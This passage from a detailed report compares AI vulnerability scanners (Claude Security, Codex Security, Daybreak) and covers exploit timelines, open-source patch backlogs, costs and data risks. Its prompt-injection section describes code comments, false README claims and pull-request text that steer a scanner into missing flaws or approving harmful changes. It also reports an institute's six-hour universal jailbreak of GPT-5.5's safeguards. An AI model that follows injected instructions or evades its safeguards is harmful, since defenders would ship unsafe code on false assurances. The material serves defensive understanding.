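But a dismissal, like a threat model, can go out of date. If the shop accepted a flaw in its stock-control page because only ten employees could open the page, and later gave its suppliers access, the finding would stay dismissed. The help page doesn't mention an expiry date for dismissals, so a team that accepts a risk should set its own reminder to review it.

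### The API, webhooks and the connector

Many security teams already track their work in other programs. Claude Security connects to them in three ways:

- Webhooks announce each new finding.
- The API lets a company's own programs read findings, resolve or reopen them, and create and manage projects.
- The connector brings findings into Claude and Claude Code, where a developer can discuss one, start a fix and mark it resolved in the same session.

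The plugin also has a command that shows the hosted service's findings in a Claude Code session.

The API and the connector can close findings as well as read them. An API token has the same permissions as the user who created it, so a badly written script could close every finding that user can resolve. A company that only wants to copy findings into a spreadsheet could create the token from an account with the View role.

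The November move to the rebuilt service disrupted some of these connections. Findings received new IDs, so a tool that imports them may treat old findings as new. Webhooks, except those for Slack, received a new secret key for signing messages. A program that checks signatures rejects the messages until someone adds the new key, and Claude Security drops them after a few retries. A team that missed this step could stop receiving alerts and assume there were no new findings.

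### Why slow fixes have become more dangerous

Publishing a patch can help attackers as well as users. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw, then attack people who have not yet installed the update. Security researchers call such a publicly disclosed flaw an N-day, in contrast to a zero-day, and use the term "patch gap" for the period before everyone has updated.

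Defenders used to have some time to install a patch, because working backward from it to an exploit took skilled people days or weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much language models shorten this work. The Anthropic study, published on June 8, gave the company's models recent security patches for two products and measured whether they could build working exploits for the flaws:

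| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel, the core of the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| How quickly updates reach users | Median of 19 days from the public fix to the release | About 7 days to reach 90% of devices in a managed fleet |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The fix for the first flaw had been public for 18 days before Mozilla released it in a new version of Firefox. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each.

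Defenders could not have relied on Microsoft's own forecasts to decide which updates could wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely to be exploited.

These exploits were not complete attacks. The Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defenses. The Windows exploits gave full control of a machine, but only to someone who already had an ordinary user account on it. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so the Opus result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. But building the exploit used to require rare expertise, and the study is good evidence that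 a strong model can now do it in hours.

How much this matters to a Claude Security customer depends on who runs the customer's software. If the online shop keeps its code private and runs its own website, attackers can't compare the old and new code, and the patch protects every visitor once the shop updates the site. A company that sells software for other people to install has a much harder problem, because anyone who studies its update can find the flaw, while Claude Security may already show the finding as fixed.

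The shop has the same problem with the open-source libraries it uses. Anyone can read a library's fix as soon as the maintainers publish it, sometimes before they release a new version. The shop is exposed until it installs that version, however quickly it fixes its own code.

### What Anthropic has published about customers' fixes

According to Anthropic's May 22 update on Project Glasswing, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the public beta launched, or about 100 a day. That is a lot for a new product, and it shows that many teams acted on the reports.

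But the update doesn't give the number of findings, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate what share customers fixed. It also omits the severity of the patched flaws, the number of companies involved and how Anthropic counted patches. A few large customers could account for most of the patches.

In October, Anthropic's figures had the opposite gap. Cornelißen's report gives a figure of more than a million vulnerabilities found since April, but no number of fixes. If customers had kept patching 100 a day, they would have fixed about 17,000 by then, less than 2% of a million. Use of the service had grown a great deal since May, so the real number is probably much higher. Anthropic could publish that number, because the service already records which findings are fixed.

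### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic publishes much more about the flaws it finds in open-source projects through its own research. For most of 2026, an outside security firm usually checked a suspected flaw first and wrote a report for the maintainers. By industry convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

The table compares Anthropic's figures for May, as collected in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, with those on Anthropic's public dashboard in November:

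| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Review sped up, but the models found suspected flaws faster than people could review them. On October 8, Anthropic reported over 29,000 suspected flaws, of which it had reviewed about 6,000. It blamed a shortage of people to validate them. By November, about 31,600 were waiting for review, up from 21,100 in May.

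More reviewers alone would not clear the backlog. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers through this process. Some of the remaining flaws were duplicates, and Anthropic says limited capacity has kept it from reporting many other confirmed flaws. It sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

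Maintainers have not kept up with the reports either. They had acknowledged 91% of them in May and 71% in November. In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to the 90-day period having barely begun. That no longer explains the lack of patches for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those reports would still have had no patch more than five months later.

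Some of those reports were mistaken or described flaws that maintainers had decided not to fix. Anthropic also misses some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them. But the delay is too large for these reasons to explain all of it.

In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. They had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, as seems likely, it leaves out the slowest cases and makes maintainers look faster than they are.

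### Why companies can fix flaws faster

Anthropic says the difference arises because companies are fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. A company's developers chose to run the scan, know how the software is used and can do the work during paid hours. They can also correct the scanner's threat model, change the code and update the website without asking anyone outside the company.

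An open-source maintainer may receive the same finding from a stranger, in the evening, along with several poor AI-generated reports from other people. The maintainer has to check whether the finding is correct, write a patch that suits thousands of unknown users, release it and sometimes publish an advisory. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) likewise argued that AI companies in general were finding flaws faster than anyone could assess them.

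This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of figures can't show how much faster companies are. Many of the 2,100 patches may fix minor flaws in small internal programs, and nobody knows how many findings those customers left open.

Mozilla's experience suggests that paid staff matter more than whether the code is private. Firefox is open source, yet Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla employs engineers to maintain the browser and had agreed to work with Anthropic.

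Anthropic has put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW. The fund's grants will support patching, automated scanning and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. If maintainers can spend the credits only on AI models, the grants will help draft patches but won't pay anyone to review them.

### OSS Scanner sends reports without human review

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic opened on October 8, removes one of the delays by sending findings straight from the model to projects that opt in. The projects' maintainers then check the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as a fast track for established, security-critical projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

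*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an early test in which penetration testers examined 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical across 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better.

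Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as untrusted, how to rate severity and what kind of patches they want. Unreviewed findings have no mandatory 90-day deadline, but Anthropic can start one if it later validates a report. Projects can pause the reports or leave the program.

Curl's maintainers joined at the end of October and had a less favorable experience. On November 5, they received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of them rated low and one medium, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict on the 45:

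- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were bugs with no security impact;
- 3 were not bugs;
- 1 was completely wrong.

The scanner was therefore good at finding mistakes but poor at judging which ones mattered for security. Curl is a hard test because other AI scanners had already searched it, and its maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. The penetration testers had also looked only at findings rated high or critical, and curl received no findings with those ratings.

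Many of the reports came with proposed patches. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read a long report and write the fix. The recommended fix for the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code in curl with code that created the vulnerability the report warned about.

The team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems by November 18, less than two weeks after the email. Stenberg was glad to have the bugs reported but considered most of them theoretical, since no user had run into them. He wrote that curl may reconsider taking part if later reports are equally trivial.

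## Cost, data handling and the risks of running the scanner

Anthropic charges Claude Security customers for the AI usage their projects generate and adds no platform fee. Customers must let Anthropic read their code and store a list of the code's unfixed flaws, which some companies' data rules forbid. The plugin suits those companies better, but anyone who can edit a pull request can take control of its automated scans on GitHub.

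### What customers pay for

Anthropic charges for each token, which is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude Security customers pay the "direct token cost" of scanning code, writing the threat model, answering questions in the project's chat and checking fixes.

Customers can set a separate spend limit for Claude Security and see each project's daily and month-to-date costs. The limit is useful because Claude decides when to scan and how much to read, so costs can rise when developers are busy. The help page doesn't explain what happens to a scan that reaches the limit.

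Anthropic launched the rebuilt service with an offer of up to $25,000 in credits a month for two months. Credits apply automatically, and unused credit doesn't carry over. The second month ends on December 21 for organizations that already had the Enterprise plan on October 21, 2026. For everyone else, the offer ends by December 31, even if their two months haven't finished.

The credits may have hidden a rise in some customers' costs. When Anthropic moved old projects to the new service, those with an active scan schedule normally switched to continuous monitoring automatically. A team that used to pay for one scan a month may now have a project that scans weekly or daily, and it will pay for those scans once the credits end. Checking the daily cost before then would help the team estimate its future bills. Anyone with the Full role on a project can pause its scans.

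### What one scan might cost

The only published bill for a single Claude Security scan appears to be Classmethod's, from May. Classmethod paid $7.50 to scan its practice application of a few hundred lines with Opus 4.7. The service required at least $600 of unspent budget before it would start the scan.

Classmethod didn't publish the number of tokens, but current prices allow a rough comparison with the Mythos models. The price depends on whether the model is reading new text, rereading text from Anthropic's temporary cache, or writing. The table combines the current version of Anthropic's *Pricing* with a slightly older one. The Mythos 5.2 prices for new text and output are inferred from its cache and fast-mode prices.

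| Model | New text, per million tokens | Cached text, per million | Output, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| Mythos 5 | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 |
| Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |

If the $7.50 scan read a million tokens of new text ($5) and wrote 100,000 tokens ($2.50), the same work would cost $15 on Mythos 5 or 5.1 and $12 on Mythos 5.2.

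But several agents often read the same files, so much of the text may have come from the cache. If the scan instead read ten million cached tokens ($5) and wrote 100,000, it would still have cost $7.50 on Opus 4.7. The same scan would cost $15 on Mythos 5, $7.50 on Mythos 5.1 and $6 on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic doesn't disclose which Mythos version runs the scans, so a customer can't tell from the price list whether the move from Opus made scanning more expensive.

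These estimates leave out the charge for writing text to the cache, and they assume that each model uses the same number of tokens. A Mythos model might use more because it reads more files or reasons for longer. The current service also writes a threat model and keeps scanning after the baseline. A company can't estimate its cost by scaling $7.50 in proportion to the size of its code, because a large program has many more connections between files for Claude to trace.

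Using Mythos models outside Claude Security has led to larger bills. Tenable reported that one of its analysts used more than 10 billion tokens of Mythos Preview in a month, which cost $41,700, an amount the launch credit would not have covered. Tenable estimated that continuing at this rate would cost about $500,000 a year per analyst, and it considered the model too expensive for everyday scanning.

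That estimate is a poor guide to an ordinary Claude Security bill. Tenable's experts used their own setup, and their tests included building exploits and taking apart compiled programs. After the baseline scan, Claude Security mostly scans changes, which should take far fewer tokens than repeated full scans. Tenable also points out a cost that applies more widely, which is paying experienced engineers to check the findings. Anthropic's bill doesn't include that expense.

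Chang (2026) reported a similar trade-off in *Anthropic's Mythos finds far more vulnerabilities but drives sharply higher scanning costs*. In early company trials, Mythos found about five times as many critical vulnerabilities as existing scanners, but the token bills forced companies to rethink their budgets and where they used Mythos.

### What customers hand over

Claude Security needs read access to every repository in a project. A company that runs its own Git server also has to let Anthropic's computers connect to it over the internet. Tenable argues that access to source code is the defenders' main advantage over outside attackers, who usually lack it. An attacker who stole the code could run a similar AI scan, so companies have more reason to protect the credentials that give access to their repositories.

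The findings are more sensitive than the code because they describe where the flaws are and how to exploit them. People can sometimes see findings for code they aren't allowed to read. If a project's owner leaves the company, the project passes to another person, who can read its findings even without access to the repositories on GitHub. After the November move, members with permission to view all projects could also see projects that had been private.

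For example, the online shop might let only five developers read its billing code. A manager who inherited the Claude Security project could still read exactly how to obtain other customers' invoices. The shop should therefore review access to its projects as carefully as access to its code, and check who reads the Slack channel that receives alerts.

Claude Security doesn't support zero data retention, and the help page doesn't give a retention period for code or findings. Anthropic may keep data to comply with the law or deal with misuse. The service has to store some data because it tracks flaws for months and records which findings a team has dismissed.

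The service doesn't work with customer-managed encryption keys either. These let a company control the keys that encrypt the data its supplier stores, and make the data unreadable by withdrawing them. Enabling customer-managed keys disables Claude Security for the whole organization, so an administrator who did this to satisfy an auditor could accidentally stop every scan.

### When the plugin is a better choice

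Anthropic recommends the plugin for customers who need zero data retention or have to use Claude through another cloud provider. The plugin can also scan code on a server that Anthropic's computers can't reach, because it reads a copy on the user's own machine.

| | Hosted service | Plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agents run | On Anthropic's systems | In the user's Claude Code session |
| Scanning model | A Mythos model | Any suitable model on the user's account |
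| Zero data retention | Not available | Depends on the account, provider and model |
| Where findings are | In the customer's Claude organization | In a folder on the user's computer |
| New code changes | Scanned automatically | Scanned when a user or an automated job starts a scan |
| Payment | Token cost | The plan's usage allowance or the provider's charges |

The model has to read the code it scans, so Anthropic's product page is misleading when it advertises the plugin as "keeping all code inside your environment". In its documentation, Anthropic asks users to specify the provider that "receives your code". A company that forbids any outside processing of its code can't use the plugin with Anthropic's models, but one that permits a particular cloud provider may be able to.

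Using the plugin doesn't guarantee zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable models require 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention for now, but Anthropic plans to replace this exception with a system that monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

Plugin users give up scans with Mythos, continuous monitoring by default and the shared list that tracks each fix. The effect of losing Mythos is unclear. Anthropic reports that on CVE Rediscovery, a benchmark named after the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. If the hosted service still runs an older Mythos model, a plugin user with Opus 5.5 may lose little. But Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, which most plugin users can't switch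 off.

Safeguards can also interrupt a scan. When a Fable model's safeguards flag a request on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, the request may end in a refusal instead of moving to an Opus model, depending on how the company has set up its account.

People on ordinary plans may run into usage limits first. In *I tried the new Claude Code feature, the locally self-contained vulnerability scanner*, Ikeda (2026) used up a Team plan's five-hour allowance in about 40 minutes. Scanning a personal project took five attempts, partly because Ikeda cleared the session between attempts and lost the earlier progress. Ikeda had also left Fable 5 selected, which costs more than an Opus model. Ikeda therefore recommends full scans at important moments, such as before a release, and scans of changes at other times.

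A report on the user's own computer can leak too. The plugin marks its report folder so that Git ignores it, but some packaging and deployment tools don't follow that setting, so the shop could accidentally publish a list of the flaws in its code along with its website. Anthropic advises moving these folders elsewhere before deploying.

### How text in the code can steer a scan

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI model in material the model will read. The attack can work because the model receives both its real instructions and the material as text, and may not distinguish between them. For example, an attacker could add a comment to the shop's refund code telling any AI reviewer that the file is safe and needs no further checks. The comment might lead a model to treat the file as safe, even though a compiler would ignore it.

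The attacker could also hide a flaw without writing an instruction, by falsely stating in the README file that only staff can reach the refund page. False statements in notes, documents and lists of findings from other scanners could have the same effect, and Anthropic tells plugin users to supply only material they trust.

Anthropic states that the plugin treats everything in a repository as data to review, never as instructions. This should help, but the protection depends on the model following the rule every time. For code that users don't trust, Anthropic recommends running the whole session in a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files and network connections the session can reach. These restrictions apply even if the model follows instructions in the code, but the report could still be inaccurate.

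The plugin's command for starting scans from a shell includes a sandbox, but only on Linux. Windows users have to switch the sandbox off to use the command. The scan then runs with the user's own access to the computer, which makes a successful injection more dangerous.

The hosted service also reads text that outsiders may have written, such as comments in open-source components. That text could include instructions meant to mislead the scanner, an attack called prompt injection, which the service's help page doesn't cover. An attacker would first have to get the instructions into a branch or document that the project uses. The most likely result would be a missed flaw or bad advice about a fix.

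### Automated scans of pull requests

The risk is greater in the plugin's GitHub Actions job, which scans proposed changes before anyone has accepted them. Anthropic warns that anyone who can add text or code to a pull request's branch can:

- steer the scan;
- make it run their code;
- make it send requests to the model at the expense of the account that owns the job's credential.

If the shop uses the job to block unsafe changes, a contractor or an outsider who had stolen an employee's GitHub account could submit a harmful change with text that causes the scanner to approve it. By default, the job fails for pull requests from forks, separate copies of a repository that outside contributors often use to propose changes.

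Anthropic recommends using the job only in repositories where the owner trusts everyone who can push (upload) changes, but attackers can sometimes gain that trust easily. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns about a GitHub setting that requires approval only for a person's first contribution, because an attacker can correct a spelling mistake first and submit malicious code later.

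The job should also have its own credential for the model, with a low spending limit and access only to what the scan needs. If someone misuses the credential, the shop can cancel it without interrupting its other AI tools, and the limit would cap the bill.

On a public repository, the job's review, summary or downloadable report can reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Anthropic advises people who need to keep findings private to scan in their own session instead.

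A passing check doesn't always mean Claude examined the change. In Anthropic's sample setup, draft pull requests pass without a scan until their author marks them ready for review. Updates from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating outside packages, also pass unscanned, so a person has to review them.

These risks also affect other companies' coding agents. The security firm Trail of Bits offers guidance, the *agentic actions auditor*, for finding places where an attacker's text can reach an AI agent in GitHub Actions. It covers Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation for the plugin doesn't estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

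### Using it with other security tools

Anthropic advises people to run the plugin alongside static analysis, dependency scanning and code review, and not to replace their existing tools with it. Dependency scanning compares the outside packages in a program with lists of known vulnerabilities. Each method is good at finding different problems, as the online shop shows:

| Method | A problem it would be likely to catch |
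|---|---|
| Static analysis | A password written directly into the code |
| Dependency scanning | An old payment library with a published vulnerability |
| Claude Security or the plugin | An invoice page that never checks who owns the invoice |
| Review by a colleague | A refund rule that works as written but isn't what the company wanted |

Anthropic's reason is that Claude examines code as a human researcher would, while the other tools apply fixed checks. A fixed rule produces the same result every time on the same code, so a team can rely on it to block a known mistake. Tenable found that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs of Mythos Preview. The company concluded that rule-based tools should remain the core of a security program, partly because auditors want results they can reproduce. Tenable sells security tools, but Anthropic also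 acknowledges that its scans vary.

Fixed rules are also cheap enough to run on every change, and persuasive wording in a code comment can't change their findings. But many static analyzers let developers silence a warning with a special comment, so reviewers should watch for those.

The methods can also improve each other. The plugin can exchange findings with other scanners in SARIF, a standard format that GitHub and many other tools read. Tenable suggests feeding a model's best findings into existing static analysis. For instance, after Claude has found the flaw in the shop's invoice page, a developer could write a static analysis rule that requires an ownership check wherever the program loads an invoice.

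## OpenAI's cyber defense programs and the security vendors

OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, does much the same job as Claude Security. The main technical difference is that Codex Security tries to reproduce a suspected flaw in a test environment before reporting it. The two companies began 2026 with different rules about who could use their models for security work, but by December they were much more alike. Many large security companies now work with both.

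### From Aardvark to Daybreak

OpenAI began testing its scanner, then called Aardvark, with a small group of customers in October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). On March 6, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's limited preview, OpenAI renamed it Codex Security, after its coding agent Codex. It offered the scanner as a research preview to customers on ChatGPT's Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, with the first month free.

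OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people who do security work. It checks users' identities and then makes OpenAI's models less likely to refuse their requests. In May, OpenAI introduced the name Daybreak, which now covers the scanner, the access program and a series of specialized cyber models.

| Date | Step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Aardvark | Private beta of the scanner |
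| February 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer refusals for verified defenders |
| March 6 | Codex Security | Aardvark gets a new name and a wider preview |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | A model trained to accept more security work, for vetted users |
| April 30 and May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Announcement, then a limited preview |
| May 11 | Daybreak | One name for OpenAI's cyber defense work |
| June 22 | Daybreak expansion | Full GPT-5.5-Cyber, a program for security vendors and help for open-source projects |
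| August 10 | Daybreak Blue and Red | Two tiers of access, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | A stronger model for a few approved organizations |

In late 2026, OpenAI sells the scanner in several forms. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* lists Daybreak Defense Factory, a hosted service that scans and patches code, and a plugin that runs in Codex and stores its findings on the user's computer. Anthropic divides its products similarly. OpenAI also offers pull request checks and a command-line tool.

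Defense Factory grew out of an urgent project to secure OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a repeating process in which the company lists its systems, looks for flaws, tests them, assigns each one to an owner and verifies the fix. A shared file records the findings from each step so later scans don't have to start over.

### How Codex Security works

Codex Security scans code in four steps:

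1. It reads the repository and writes a threat model covering what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The team can edit this.
2. It searches for vulnerabilities and ranks them by the harm they could do in that system.
3. It tries to reproduce suspected flaws in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a test attack can't damage anything.
4. It proposes a patch. A person reviews the patch and can turn it into a pull request.

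OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a service that works with GitHub repositories and, after setup, examines new code commit by commit. Claude Security also supports GitLab, Bitbucket and other hosts.

The sandbox could give the online shop better evidence about its invoice page. With a working test copy of the shop, the agent could create two customers, log in as one and request the other's invoice. If the invoice appeared, the developers would have a demonstration they could repeat. Claude Security would instead give them a written argument that traces the attack through the code.

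Anthropic's experience supports this approach, since false positives fell close to zero when teams made the verifier build a working attack. But the sandbox has to resemble the real system. If the real shop uses a separate gateway to check who owns an invoice, and the sandbox leaves the gateway out, the attack will succeed in the test and fail on the website. The test can also miss a real flaw, for instance if the sandbox has no payment service and the agent can't reach the flawed page.

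Customers can reduce these errors by giving Codex Security an environment that matches their project, although someone has to build and maintain that environment. OpenAI promises sandbox tests only "where possible", so customers should check whether a finding includes a successful reproduction.

Codex Security also learns from corrections. If a user changes a finding's severity, the service can use the change to refine the threat model for later scans. This carries the same risk as telling Claude to update its threat model.

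| | Claude Security | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A Claude Mythos model, version not stated | OpenAI's "frontier models", not named individually |
| How it validates flaws | Claude tries to disprove each finding in several stages | The agent tries to reproduce flaws in a sandbox where possible |
| Who is eligible | Claude Enterprise customers | ChatGPT Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers in the March preview |
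| How patches arrive | A user starts a Claude Code session, reviews the change and opens a pull request | The service proposes a patch, which a user can turn into a pull request |
| Published results | 2,100 vulnerabilities patched in three weeks; over a million found by October | Over 3,000 critical and high vulnerabilities fixed by April 14; later totals for all findings |
| Published true-positive rate | None | None |

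The eligibility rules for Codex Security have been less clear than the table suggests. In July, OpenAI published the command-line tool's code under an open license, but the scanner behind it was still in a limited beta for approved customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*). Developers without approval could read and change the tool but couldn't run a scan. OpenAI's current help page describes the plugin as the easiest way to use Daybreak and mentions an approval requirement only for the Blue and Red tiers.

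### What OpenAI's results measure

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that Codex Security had "contributed to" fixing over 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities by April 14, less than six weeks after its launch. This figure is more informative than Anthropic's count of 2,100 patches in one respect, because it excludes minor flaws. But OpenAI doesn't explain how much the scanner had to contribute for a fix to count.

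The share of serious findings that customers fixed is also unclear. In the 30 days before the March launch, Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits in the beta and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. If it kept reporting serious findings at that rate, customers had fixed well under half of them by mid-April. But some would have been false positives, and others may have needed more time to fix.

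OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June 22 the service had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's systems had automatically classified over 500,000 as fixed.

The automatic total deserves more caution because OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the software decides that a flaw is gone. A finding could disappear because a developer deleted an old feature for other reasons. The June totals also include findings of every severity, so they don't show that serious fixes grew from 3,000 to more than 500,000.

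OpenAI reported in March that false-positive rates had fallen by more than half during the beta, and that findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%. Without the starting rate, a customer can't tell whether most of the findings are real, because the false-positive rate could have fallen from 80% to 35% or from 10% to 4%.

OpenAI publishes clearer figures for Patch the Planet, its program for open-source software. The company pays security researchers to check findings and patches before they reach a project's maintainers. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program has identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458.

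Maintainers therefore accepted about 69% of the patches, equal to 24% of the issues found. On Anthropic's November dashboard, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. The projects, dates and counting rules differ, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's method works better. But a shortage of maintainers' time held up many of Anthropic's reports, and paying someone to write and test patches addresses that shortage directly.

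### What Trusted Access unlocks

General-purpose models refuse some requests from defenders because attackers make the same ones. Trusted Access for Cyber deals with this by checking who is asking. According to Willison (2026), individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with a published flaw in React Server Components, software used to build websites. A user asks for a working exploit:

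- Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, or offers safer help such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. If the user then asks it to attack a live website, it declines.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack on the live target, which a tester with the owner's permission may need.

The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive, and OpenAI didn't expect it to be much more capable. The full version in June was both more permissive and more capable. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, it scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

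In August, OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds the specialized cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each model carries out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
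|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference on these requests. It may help much more with tasks the test didn't cover, such as analyzing malware or checking a patch, but a penetration tester would clearly need Red access.

The more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the general GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI tested models on finding vulnerabilities in a repository and writing them up. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A team that only wants to find and fix flaws in its own code may therefore gain little from a specialized model.

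GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is a larger advance. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of which were previously unknown. The Linux exploits could give an attacker full control of a machine, but only if the attacker already had an ordinary account on it.

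### The UK test of GPT-5.5

On April 30, the day Claude Security's public beta opened, the UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation that found GPT-5.5 about as capable in cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available a week earlier, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to selected organizations.

The institute used 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference was within the margin of error. The institute's earlier report gave Mythos Preview a score of 73%, which is another reason not to rank the two models on this test.

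GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the gap. Neither model finished the simulation of an industrial control system.

As in its earlier report on Mythos Preview, the institute mostly tested how well GPT-5.5 attacks, not how well it finds flaws in source code. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, nevertheless treated the results as evidence about finding flaws.

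The institute also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. In six hours, its researchers developed a universal jailbreak that bypassed them for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked.

### What near-parity means for Anthropic's restriction

The result weakens the case for restricting Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other companies' models caught up, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which performed comparably on the institute's tests, just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A skilled attacker who couldn't get access to Mythos Preview could try to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards instead.

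The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed the extra caution, or that it might really have limited the release because it was short of computing power. The evaluation can't show why Anthropic limited the release. Anthropic also decided on April 7, before GPT-5.5 was available, so near-parity on April 30 doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable at the time.

The result also does not show that releasing Mythos Preview would have been harmless. The six-hour jailbreak is evidence that safeguards on a public model can fail, and a second public model would have given attackers another set of safeguards to try to bypass. A newer version of Mythos Preview did much better in the institute's May update, so the models may no longer have been equally capable by then.

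The restriction also hurt defenders. From April until August, Claude Security scanned customers' code with Opus models. Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on the institute's hardest tasks, less than GPT-5.5 and slightly less than the older GPT-5.4. Those scores don't measure scanning, but they show that Anthropic was asking its customers to rely on a noticeably weaker model than the one OpenAI was selling access to.

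Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. Soon afterwards, he announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests and was released only to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 itself available to everyone, whereas Anthropic had withheld the underlying model.

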